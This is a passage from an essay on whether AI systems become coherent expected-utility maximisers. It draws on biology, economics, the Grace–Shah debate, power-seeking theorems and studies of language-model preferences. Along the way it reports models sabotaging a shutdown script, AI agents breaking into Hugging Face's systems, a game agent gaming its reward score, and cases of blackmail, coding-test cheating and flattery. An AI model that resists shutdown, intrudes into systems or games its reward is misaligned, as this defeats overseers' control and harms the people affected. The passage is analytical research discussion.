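A test that fixes the cell's aim beforehand gives stronger evidence. Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002) used a computer model of metabolism in the bacterium *E. coli* that assumed the cell maximises its growth. Such models also yield a value for each resource, much like the values Wentworth described. The bacterium was poorly adapted to glycerol and at first grew on it more slowly than the model predicted, so it was not yet maximising growth. The researchers then kept it on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations.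 Its growth rate repeatedly evolved up to the optimum predicted in advance and settled there, though it could have stopped well short.

### Jays, slime moulds and monkeys

Animals' choices offer a more direct test of transitivity. Waite (2001), in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays*, let jays choose among one raisin 28 centimetres inside a tube, two raisins at 42 centimetres and three at 56 centimetres. Every jay preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one raisin to three. No utility function over these three options fits those preferences.

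The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that likes food and avoids light. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2011) offered it foods of different quality in light and dark places. Its preferences were transitive when it chose between two options at a time. It was roughly indifferent between a rich food in the light and a medium one in the dark, but it favoured the medium one when a poor food in the dark was added. If only the food and the light matter, this change breaks the same condition that Sen's dinner guest broke by refusing the last apple.

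Such results can reflect differences in hunger rather than inconsistent preferences. Animals have to learn about their options by trying them, so birds trained with an extra option may eat more or less than the others and end up with a different level of hunger. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) tested this with starlings. An inferior third option affected the birds' choices when their hunger differed between the two conditions, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference. This tested the hunger explanation, whereas simply declaring that food for a hungry bird is a different outcome would not have. Hunger is a less likely explanation for the slime mould's choices, because it didn't need training.

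Capuchin monkeys can learn to buy food with tokens. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos made one food cheaper and gave the monkeys fewer tokens, so that they could still afford roughly what they had bought before. The monkeys bought more of the cheaper food. Buying less of it would have violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

The monkeys also chose between two experimenters who each gave one piece of apple half the time and two pieces the other half. One experimenter showed the monkey one piece and sometimes added another. The other showed two pieces and sometimes took one away. The monkeys traded with the first about 71 per cent of the time, which looks like an aversion to losing something they had expected. This doesn't strictly refute the claim that they maximise a utility function over pieces of apple, because an agent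 that is indifferent between two equal gambles may choose either as often as it likes. To refute the claim, the experimenters would have had to show that the monkeys still preferred the first gamble when the second was slightly better.

### People and their budgets

Experiments on people can use many more choices. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each decision, participants chose a point on an on-screen line to divide a budget between two accounts. The computer then paid out one of the accounts, chosen with equal chances. The slope of the line varied between decisions, so money in one account could be cheaper than in the other, and the lines crossed often enough to reveal inconsistent choices.

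People's average score on Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 is perfect consistency, was 0.88. This was well above the 0.66 for simulated people who chose at random, but below the usual threshold of 0.95. Many people did not exactly maximise a stable utility function over these payments, though many came fairly close.

People who scored one standard deviation higher also had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even when the researchers took account of several other differences between them. This suggests the score measures more than skill at a computer task, though it doesn't show that consistency made people richer.

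A person can have a perfect efficiency index of 1 without calculating utilities. For example, someone who always spends half the budget on each account out of habit would score 1, because their choices maximise log x + log y, where x and y are the amounts in the two accounts.

The experiment can also test narrower classes of utility function. A person who always puts everything in the first account passes the ordinary test, because they might care only about that account. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so someone who cares only about money and its chances should never buy more of the more expensive one. To check for this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror image, in which the accounts swap places. For the person who always picks the first account, the combined choices are inconsistent whenever that account is the more expensive one.

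Expected utility is a narrower hypothesis still, and the findings on it are less clear. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020) applied new methods to the Dutch data. Of the people whose choices fitted some increasing utility function, more than half also fitted expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, used a different measure on three large experiments and emphasised that many people's choices were consistent with utility maximisation but not with expected utility. In both studies, a sizeable group made choices that fitted some utility function but not expected utility, as the Allais paradox would suggest. Evidence that people maximise some utility function is therefore not enough to support a forecast that they maximise expected utility.

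### Frameworks and models

Economists argued for decades about whether utility theory predicts anything. In *Economic Philosophy* (1962), Joan Robinson called utility "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". She objected that utility is defined as whatever makes people want to buy things, and that people's purchases are then taken as evidence that those things have utility. Paul Samuelson had conceded in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) that economists could use the idea in a circular way. But he argued that utility theory also restricts how purchases can change with prices and incomes, and that data could in principle refute those restrictions.

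Robinson and Samuelson were discussing different claims. Robinson criticized the claim that people buy what has the most utility for them, which doesn't specify what utility depends on. Samuelson's restrictions apply to a buyer who has one unchanging utility function over quantities of particular goods. George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) later urged economists to assume that tastes stay the same and to look for changes in prices and incomes instead, because a change in tastes can explain any purchase.

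Expected utility theory is a framework for building models. Each model specifies the outcomes, the options, the agent's beliefs and the class of utility functions, and its predictions can turn out to be wrong. The jays' choices refuted any model in which utility depends only on the three combinations of raisins and distance. They didn't refute the framework, because someone can build another model in which, for example, a jay's hunger changes between choices. A framework loses support gradually, as its models keep failing, the repairs produce no new predictions, and a rival framework does better.

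This distinction settles much of the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky. In a comment on the published chat, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was treating probability theory, a body of valid reasoning, as the same kind of thing as Newton's theory of gravity, a claim about the world. He thought Ngo should instead ask how we know that a particular thing in the world ends up close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to apply. When people use calculus to study planets, everyone knows what each quantity stands for. He thought that using expected utility theory outside a few artificial settings was more like applying a theory of fluids to the economy because money flows. He wanted new predictions mainly to tell a well-defined idea from a suggestive metaphor.

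If Yudkowsky's question is the right one, somebody has to answer it separately for advanced AI. Ibarra and colleagues answered it for *E. coli* on glycerol by taking growth as the aim and calculating how fast the cells should grow. People who forecast that advanced AI will maximise expected utility have usually neither specified the outcomes nor predicted a number, so the success of models in other fields gives their forecast little support.

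### The charge that predictions of doom are untestable

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, responded that November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory that applies only to future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

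They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events after the fact. According to the essay, neither predicted language models, or that it would be easy to make systems this capable behave in a friendly way, yet both maintained that their theory had always been compatible with the results. The book's online appendix lists cases of AI systems blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all these things, so the cases fit human-like drives better. The book also describes friendly behaviour as weak evidence because many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

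This criticism is broader than the one against coherence arguments. The book's main claim is about which preferences training produces, and an AI could maximise expected utility perfectly and still have kind preferences. But both forecasts have the problem that they apply mostly to systems nobody can yet observe.

S.K., a forum writer, replied in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that the absence of AI systems plotting to kill everyone proves little, because no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. S.K. also points to behaviour that seems hard to call human, such as a version of ChatGPT becoming obsessed with spirals. Others answered that an argument about the future can be logically sound without experiments, and that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems.

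S.K.'s first point is fair, since a theory shouldn't lose support when behaviour it didn't predict fails to appear. But if both sides expect weak systems to behave harmlessly, that behaviour can't support the theory either. Anyone who counts strange behaviour in those systems as confirmation should say beforehand what normal behaviour would count against the theory. Similarly, the logical argument can derive a conclusion about superintelligence from premises about how training shapes preferences, but whether training works that way is an empirical question.

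In an older dispute of this kind, one participant argued that if two people predict the same events until the very end, neither can use those events to refute the other. Another replied that some theories have a worse problem. A prediction that the sky will be green can be wrong, and so can a prediction that it will be another colour, but a theory that allows either colour can't be.

Experiments on shutdown can make a forecast about AI more exact. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script before they had finished a set of maths problems, and linked this to Omohundro's 2008 prediction. Neel Nanda described a follow-up in which the models' written reasoning suggested they were trying to complete their assigned task. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, resistance fell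 to zero. A member of the Palisade team replied that some models in Palisade's tests still resisted after many explicit instructions, and that putting the instructions where developers normally put them made resistance more common.

Omohundro's argument, as he stated it, doesn't specify which of these results to expect. A system whose goal is to finish its maths problems and one whose goal is to follow instructions both have a reason to resist shutdown until someone tells them that shutdown comes first. A model that specifies which outcomes matter to the system distinguishes the two. If the only outcome that matters is the number of problems solved, the new instruction should make no difference unless it changes what the system expects to happen, and a fall in resistance to zero refutes that model.

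## Whether training and competition make systems coherent

To predict whether an AI system will resist shutdown, an observer has to know which outcomes matter to it, and can look for evidence in the process that produced it. If training rewards a model only for solving maths problems, there is some reason to expect it to act as though solved problems matter, and to avoid wasting effort in ways that leave it with fewer of them. This causal version of the coherence argument requires only a process that scores behaviour and keeps what scores well, not a trader with a money pump.

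### What training removes

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses one point for each move. The customer is four moves from the depot, so driving straight there scores 6. Sometimes the robot first drives round a three-move loop that ends back at the depot, and then it scores only 3. Reinforcement learning works roughly like this:

1. The robot makes many deliveries, with some random variation in what it does.
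2. The training program scores each delivery as a whole. If the robot takes the loop half the time, its average is 4.5.
3. The program makes actions more likely if they came before above-average scores, and less likely if they came before below-average ones. Taking the direct road is 1.5 points above average and entering the loop is 1.5 below.
4. The program repeats this until the robot hardly ever takes the loop.

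Some utility function fits the looping robot, as Shah showed, but that doesn't protect the loop from training.

Training removes only the loops that lose points. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets, and the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Its circling was a waste of time if the outcomes are positions on the course, but very successful if they are points.

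Training makes a system coherent about whatever the score measures, in the situations that training covers. Even there, small losses can remain. A loop that takes 3 points off the score in one delivery out of 10,000 lowers the average by 0.0003, which random variation in the scores can easily hide. If two routes score the same, training doesn't favour either. The robot can also behave as foolishly as Omohundro's bird did in front of the bumper if it meets a situation that never came up in training.

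A numerical score can also close preferential gaps, while the threat of money pumps doesn't necessarily do so. If the program gives the egg and the album 5 points each and an extra dollar 0.01, the agent will gradually learn to take the egg with the dollar over the album. The gap remains only if the difference is too small to have an effect or the developers choose a score that preserves it.

### What competition removes

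Competition acts on systems already in use, by letting some grow or spread at the expense of others. Suppose two traders start with the same amount of money and both earn 5 per cent a year, but one loses a percentage point of that to circular trades. The careful trader would take about 72 years to become twice as rich as the other. Competition favours the trader with the higher total return, and consistency is only one part of that. A trader who loses a point a year but forecasts the market well enough to earn 7 per cent would overtake them both.

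Competition can eliminate an agent that is perfectly coherent. For example, a repeated bet might triple the stake half the time and lose it the other half. Each pound staked returns £1.50 on average, so an agent that maximises its expected money, which satisfies every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom, stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any money left, while an agent that stakes a quarter of its money each time typically has about 1.8 times what it started with. If many agents face this bet, almost all the survivors will be cautious.

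### Grace's argument for a force towards goals

In her 2021 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that training, competition and an agent's own wish to reform its preferences all push systems towards coherence. She was replying to Shah, who showed that any behaviour is logically consistent with maximising utility. She thinks his argument answers the wrong question, because pressure towards coherence could make some behaviour more probable without ruling any out, and that is enough for a forecast.

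The pressure also depends on what is going on inside the system. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the program was trying to get its owner a good membership and save money, but weighed these aims differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose that it likes agreeing to things.

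Grace expects such changes to be small. If an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to value one exact sequence of trades. After the change, the agent pursues much the same aims with less waste. Grace compares the agent before the change to a company that keeps switching between three chief executives, each of whom undoes the others' policies. Few such changes would produce anything like Shah's twitching robot.

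A machine that really values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't incoherent and has no reason of its own to change, but its owner may have a reason to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the machine then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have spent $2 more than they needed to. This is a waste judged by the owner's preferences, so the owner can have a reason to retrain the machine even if the machine's preferences are consistent.

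It is harder to explain why an incoherent agent would repair itself. Grace says in a footnote that it isn't clear to her that such an agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. Suppose an agent considers an apple worth exactly $1 and also $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, and regard both trades as fair. It can lose any amount of money by repeating these trades, so it is implicitly indifferent between being rich and being poor. If someone points out the loss, the agent can reply that it got fair value every time. Its preferences give it as much reason to become less consistent as to become more consistent.

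People who find that they have traded away $50 for nothing usually care more about the lost money than about their reasons for each trade, and conclude that the trades were a mistake. A machine would need a similar tendency before it could repair itself. Training and competition don't require this tendency, because the score or bank balance exists outside the agent.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. She notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to stop people making inconsistent choices in Allais's problem. A commenter on her essay on the forum LessWrong suggested that an agent might find it easier to install a quick fix against one money pump than to put all its preferences in order. The trader in the fruit example could keep its circular preferences but refuse to buy back any fruit it had just sold.

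### Replies from Ngo and Shah

In the comments on the AI Impacts essay, Ngo objected that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but she describes a preference as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is a fact about behaviour. Ngo compares expected utility to the "health points" of a computer game character, who dies when the points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

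Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if someone proved doctors should treat patients as if they had health points, it would be a great advance in deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but thought it would mislead anyone trying to build an artificial liver, because health points contain no information about cells or metabolic pathways. He thought people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities are making the same mistake.

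The objection is less damaging to the argument from training, because developers can use the training score to say what counts as waste without finding any preferences inside the system. They still can't infer from the score what the system will pursue after training.

Shah replied that he had never disputed the step Grace was defending, because it starts from an agent that already cares about something. He said a superintelligent expert system, which answers questions from a store of rules and facts, might not care about anything, and he questioned whether the language model GPT-3 did.

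Grace then distinguished between weak goals, where outcomes sometimes affect an agent's decisions, and strong goals, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence arguments give some reason to expect weak goals to become strong ones. They also agreed that this pressure is probably absent in a system with no goals, and that nobody knows how quickly it grows as a system becomes more goal-directed. In a summary published in April 2021, AI Impacts claimed only "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, given some minimal initial goal-directedness.

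### The 2026 exchange under Shah's essay

The dispute resumed in 2026, when a commenter on Shah's essay wrote that it had missed how the coherence argument works. The commenter argued that almost any reinforcement learning environment that rewards later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles. Natural selection does the same to organisms, which is why animals mostly behave as if they could rank what they want. One can always imagine an agent with an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would "crush out" that preference.

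The commenter also cited an incident that year in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter argued that agents whose local choices reflected arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too disorganised to do this. The break-in is good evidence that AI agents can direct many steps towards one result. But like Yudkowsky's example of getting round a regulation, it tests for goal-directedness, not expected utility maximisation.

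Another commenter replied that the argument has two premises. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that does so will pursue dangerous intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources. Shah's point was that the second premise isn't enough, since an agent might want only to act at random and never plan ahead. The commenter accepted that training could make the first premise true, and thought developers were already doing this, especially when they reward answers that a program can check. They strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes by default, but knew of no theorem that guarantees it. They considered the lack of a guarantee important because it might leave room for a safe design.

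*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* also treats how people build AI as a separate matter. The two commenters disagree more about whether the coherence argument always included training than about what training does.

The first commenter's claim is right for preferences that lower a system's score. Training doesn't remove a preference about the past that leaves the score unchanged, such as a liking for one of two equally short routes. Training can also create preferences about the past, because developers sometimes grade how a system reaches a result. If a grader deducts points for every lie to the planning office, the trained system may care about honesty as well as the finished bridge.

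### Turner's power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Shah, asked what an AI system would do under most of the goals it might have, instead of arguing about what it will care about.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle permanently in room A, B or C, and its reward depends only on which of these four states it ends up in. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the states. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of them, so an optimal robot stays on in the other 18. This is true for any four different rewards.

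Turner and colleagues prove more general results of this kind. If the environment has certain symmetries and the agent puts enough weight on the distant future, actions that keep more end states within reach are optimal for most rearrangements of any reward function. They call taking such actions seeking power. The robot is no more likely to prefer room A to "off" than the reverse, but it usually stays on because it can then choose from three end states instead of one.

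The figure of three quarters depends on how we distribute the rewards. If all three rooms count as one outcome, "on", staying on is best in only half the cases. The same is true if rewards attach to sequences of commands and the robot's program keeps issuing commands, to no effect, after the robot is off. With two possible commands at each of three steps, four of the eight sequences begin by switching the robot off, so a randomly chosen reward is as likely to favour switching it off at the first step as not. As with Shah's construction, the prediction disappears when the reward can depend on every action.

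Developers also don't choose at random among the 24 possibilities. If they reward the robot for switching off when asked, they are trying to get one of the six in which "off" comes first. *Instrumental Convergence?* grants, for the sake of argument, that we should treat the desires of Sia, a superintelligent agent, as a random sample from all possible desires. But it acknowledges as a fair concern that training Sia for a task may make her more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

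A random sample may be a reasonable way to express ignorance about what training will produce, but a forecast based on it reflects that ignorance and should give way to any evidence about what training does produce. The 2021 theorems also describe optimal policies, while a trained system need only have done well enough in training.

The argument is meant to establish a much greater danger than a robot staying on. As Thorstad describes it in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the conclusion is that artificial agents with a wide variety of goals will be motivated to seek power, and will thereby disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe. A robot that keeps three rooms available has not taken anything from anyone. Reaching the conclusion also requires showing that keeping options open in the real world would mean taking them away from people, and that the system could do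 so.

### Doubts about strong coherence

Some sceptics think that training produces a different kind of mind. The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023) defines a strongly coherent system as one whose decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. DragonGod argues that no human or other animal is strongly coherent and that deep learning is unlikely to produce a system that is. The post draws on shard theory, which holds that values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, and that rewards strengthen or weaken these influences. For example, concern for a dog might strongly affect its owner's decisions at home but hardly affect them at work.

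The main evidence comes from mammal evolution. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals survive and reproduce, yet mammals appear to value them for their own sake. Evolution selected for a single quantity, the number of surviving descendants, but it produced animals that have many separate values and no concern for that quantity. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation and asks for demonstrations of systems that become more coherent as developers train them for longer or make them larger.

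The commenters who replied offered several ways to reconcile such minds with some degree of coherence:

- Different values within an agent may learn not to get in each other's way. The agent would stop wasting resources but have no reason to become a maximiser of a single function, since that would mean giving up values it has now. DragonGod asks whether readers would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of one simple utility function.
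- An agent with changeable values could still build a separate machine that maximises expected utility. People are not maximisers, and they are trying to build new kinds of AI.
- Humans may be inconsistent because they are the first species able to build a technological civilisation. They would then reach the point of building AI before evolution had time to make them any more coherent.
- Language models may already be coherent about something very narrow. They first learn to predict the next word of existing text, and training grades each prediction separately. That could make a model consistent in its predictions without giving it any preference about the world.

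The suggestion about language models follows from how they are trained. Scoring a model on how well it predicts the next word does not train it to prefer one state of the world to another. Later training that grades finished tasks may give it such a preference, at least while it is working on the task.

### Minds, tasks and processes

In a later forum discussion, another sceptic said that people become more capable by earning money, befriending powerful people and taking courses, whereas to become more coherent they go on long walks to reflect on what they want, or take psychedelic drugs. Capability is mostly knowledge of the world, while coherence requires an agent to know and change itself. An agent with limited computing power has to divide its effort between the two. People and language models also acquire a tangle of habits long before they can reflect on any of them.

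Several participants thought this misdescribed coherence. They took coherence to mean not undermining one's own goals, and thought that people who are good at making money are mostly coherent while they do it. One gave the example of someone who leaves their phone outside the bedroom because they know they would otherwise lie in bed at midnight scrolling through social media. This person only had to notice that what they did at midnight interfered with what they wanted during the day, and could do so without discovering their deepest values.

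The sceptic found another reply more plausible, that processes become coherent but the minds taking part in them need not. A participant said that any process that completes a long, complicated task has to direct all its actions towards that result, whatever the process is made of. Suppose two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a house, one for the buyer and one for the seller. Each may bargain consistently for hours, but one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it, so no single preference about the price describes the model.

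If this is right, we can infer little about the model's goals in general from a prediction about one long run of a system. The sceptic suggested that we could then worry less about goals that belong to the model itself. Others replied that the distinction between a single run and the model may not last, because developers want systems that can work for weeks and remember what they learn, and such a system would join many tasks into one long process. The sceptic doubted that developers would need to connect tasks in that way.

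### Observations that would separate the views

Both sides expect a well-trained system to avoid waste in familiar tasks that its developers grade, so success at those tasks can't settle the dispute. They differ about behaviour that training never graded. An experimenter could fix a list of outcomes in advance, take a series of increasingly capable models that developers trained in similar ways, and look for the following:

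| Test | If coherence spreads | If it stays local |
|---|---|---|
| Money pumps unlike any in training | More capable models lose less | Models avoid only the familiar kinds |
| Prices for the same goods in unrelated tasks | Prices converge | Prices keep depending on the task |
| Separate runs with opposite instructions | Both also favour some further outcome | Each favours only its own task |
| A model learns of one inconsistency and can edit its standing instructions | It adopts one price and uses it elsewhere | It corrects only the case it saw |

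For example, a model might trade ten blue balls for a red one when running a shop, but fifteen when writing a program that exchanges them. If more capable models traded about twelve in both settings, without any training on balls or on consistency, that would support Grace's claim that there is a force towards coherence. If the gap stayed at five while the models got much better at both jobs, that would support the sceptics.

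The third test would show whether the coherence belongs to the model or only to the process. The two negotiators might both try to prolong the talks or get access to more computers, even though doing so wouldn't help their clients. A shared aim like this would be evidence that the model has preferences that carry over from one task to another. An experimenter would have to check that neither the instructions nor the training had directly encouraged the aim, since a model that prolongs every conversation may only have learned that graders like long answers.

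## What coherence tests on language models find

If training makes capable systems more coherent, larger language models should already choose more consistently than smaller ones. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that they do, at least when a model has to say which of two described outcomes it prefers. The paper concluded that these models have developed value systems in a meaningful sense. Later experiments also found consistent choices, but they give reasons to doubt that this consistency carries over to other formats and tasks.

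### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues fixed a list of 500 outcomes in advance, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and required each model to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they repeated each question ten times, and they presented every pair in both orders so that a bias toward one letter would cancel out.

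They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is its variance. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 per cent and 1 into about 84 per cent. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should pick the kayak about 84 per cent of the time.

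Each outcome is assigned one average utility and one variance for all comparisons, so a model's choices may not fit them. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on held-out pairs and found that they predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. Larger models were also more decisive. For the largest, the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent.

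Some simple responders show how much these results rule out:

| How the responder chooses | Chance of a cycle among three outcomes | Correct predictions for new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 50% |
| Always "A" | 25% | 50% |
| Whichever outcome sounds more pleasant | 0% | Nearly 100% |

Pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A model that always answers "A" also appears to choose at random once its answers are averaged over both orders of the options. The largest models were clearly neither choosing at random nor always answering "A".

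The last row is harder to rule out. A fixed rating of how pleasant each description sounds is a utility function over descriptions, so a responder that uses one can be represented as a utility maximiser even if it does nothing to bring about the outcomes described. Such a rating could also pass the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and embedded the questions in programming logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models, stayed highly correlated across these changes, while randomly generated utilities did not correlate with them.

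Further tests went beyond checking for a stable ranking. One used lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. As models became more capable, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. The fitting method does not guarantee this match, because it estimates utilities from how often a model chose each outcome, not from its attitude to gambles. A responder indifferent to everything would also match perfectly, but the larger models were not indifferent. Even when the average error shrinks, particular choices, such as the usual pair in Allais's problem, can still violate the independence axiom.

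Another test used 20 short scenarios in which one situation makes a later one more or less likely. The larger the model, the more its utility for the earlier situation reflected what that situation would probably lead to. When the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion, the pattern disappeared. The models' rankings therefore seem to depend on some knowledge of cause and effect.

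Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. With ten paintings to choose from, a random answer would match 10 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the utilities predict answers in a new format, although the models only said what they would do.

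A linear formula could recover the utilities from the larger models' internal activity almost as accurately as the researchers could estimate them from choices. A model may therefore represent how good an outcome is, but this result doesn't show that it is an explicit maximiser.

### Neutral answers and preferential gaps

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as indifference between the two options. They show that counting such answers as 50–50 improves the fit of the utilities across many models.

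But the same answers could come from a preferential gap, like the one between the egg and the album. An experimenter could test for this by raising the sum from $3,000 in small steps and seeing whether GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders.

Leaving out a neutral answer matters more when the outcomes are human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, using a scale from strong preference for one side to strong preference for the other. The model again ranked some countries above others when the scale had four points and no midpoint, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when a fifth point offered that answer.

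Khan and colleagues infer that the ranking was largely a product of the question format. That may be right, but a responder who always picks the midpoint would have produced the same result without valuing anybody's life. A model could also rank consistently when forced to choose and still answer neutrally when allowed to, since people asked to break a tie may break it the same way every time. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

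Offering unequal numbers of lives would help to separate the explanations. Suppose GPT-4o could choose between saving five American lives, saving one Japanese life and "no preference". It should choose the five Americans if it values all lives equally, the Japanese person if it follows the fitted exchange rate, and "no preference" if it habitually picks the midpoint.

Khan and colleagues found that format affected other answers too. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of the full text. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before a rating shifted the models' preference between long-term and short-term attitudes by 0.77 on the study's measure of effect size, but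 shifted their preference about hierarchy by only 0.015.

These results and the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* can both be right. A ranking of 500 very different outcomes may survive a change of wording because most pairs aren't close, while answers about nearly equal options change easily. A forecast that depends on a model's ranking of nationalities also requires stable answers about nearly equal options.

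Consistency can also fail when a model gives numbers. Some software uses a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for various things, fits a utility function to the estimates and acts on the person's behalf. If the model estimates that the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a mug, it should also estimate that they would be indifferent between the lamp and the mug plus $10. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested relations of this kind and found that no single utility function faithfully summarises the estimates. Their result concerns models' estimates of somebody else's preferences, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a model ranks outcomes consistently when asked for its own preferences.

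### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model that chooses between descriptions of objects, such as a kayak, doesn't have to act on its choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a set number of times and doing it twice as many times, such as converting five temperatures to Celsius or ten. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When the tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. A model that always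 chose the shorter version, or always chose the first option, would show no such difference.

In another experiment, each model compared 900 pairs of questions and answered the one it preferred. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers wrote some to elicit the kind of text models produce when told to write whatever they like. Nearly every model ranked these "leisure" questions highest. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A high rating for "uncomfortable truth" lowered a question's score by 310 points on the chess-style scale that Wang and colleagues use, giving it a 14 per cent chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question.

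More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The researchers randomised the order of the options and removed position bias from the ratings, which was necessary because several models had a large bias. In raw choices, a model that always took the first option would produce cycles in a quarter of triplets. Fewer cycles can therefore reflect less position bias as well as steadier preferences.

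Wang and colleagues call the choices "revealed" because the model then has to do the task it chose. This method works with people because they have a reason to choose carefully when a bad choice could mean an unpleasant afternoon of sorting words. It works with a model only if the model cares what it does next, and we can't assume that it does. The results do show that models have stable dispositions to choose some tasks over others. Models also ranked question types similarly, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79, so one model's choices are a fair guide to another's.

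Budget experiments like the one on Dutch adults would offer a more demanding test. Mazeika and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which language models chose rationally in small tasks, including a handful of budget allocations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice. The survey recommends using such tests to diagnose a particular system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. It also notes that researchers must decide what counts as a budget when the chosen "bundle" is a piece of text.

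### Whether errors repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "incoherence" in a different sense in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether a model that fails at a task fails the same way each time. They reason that a powerful system pursuing the wrong goal would make consistent errors, whereas a "hot mess" would make unpredictable ones. The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

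They give a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. The correct answers are fixed beforehand, so the measure doesn't require fitting a utility function.
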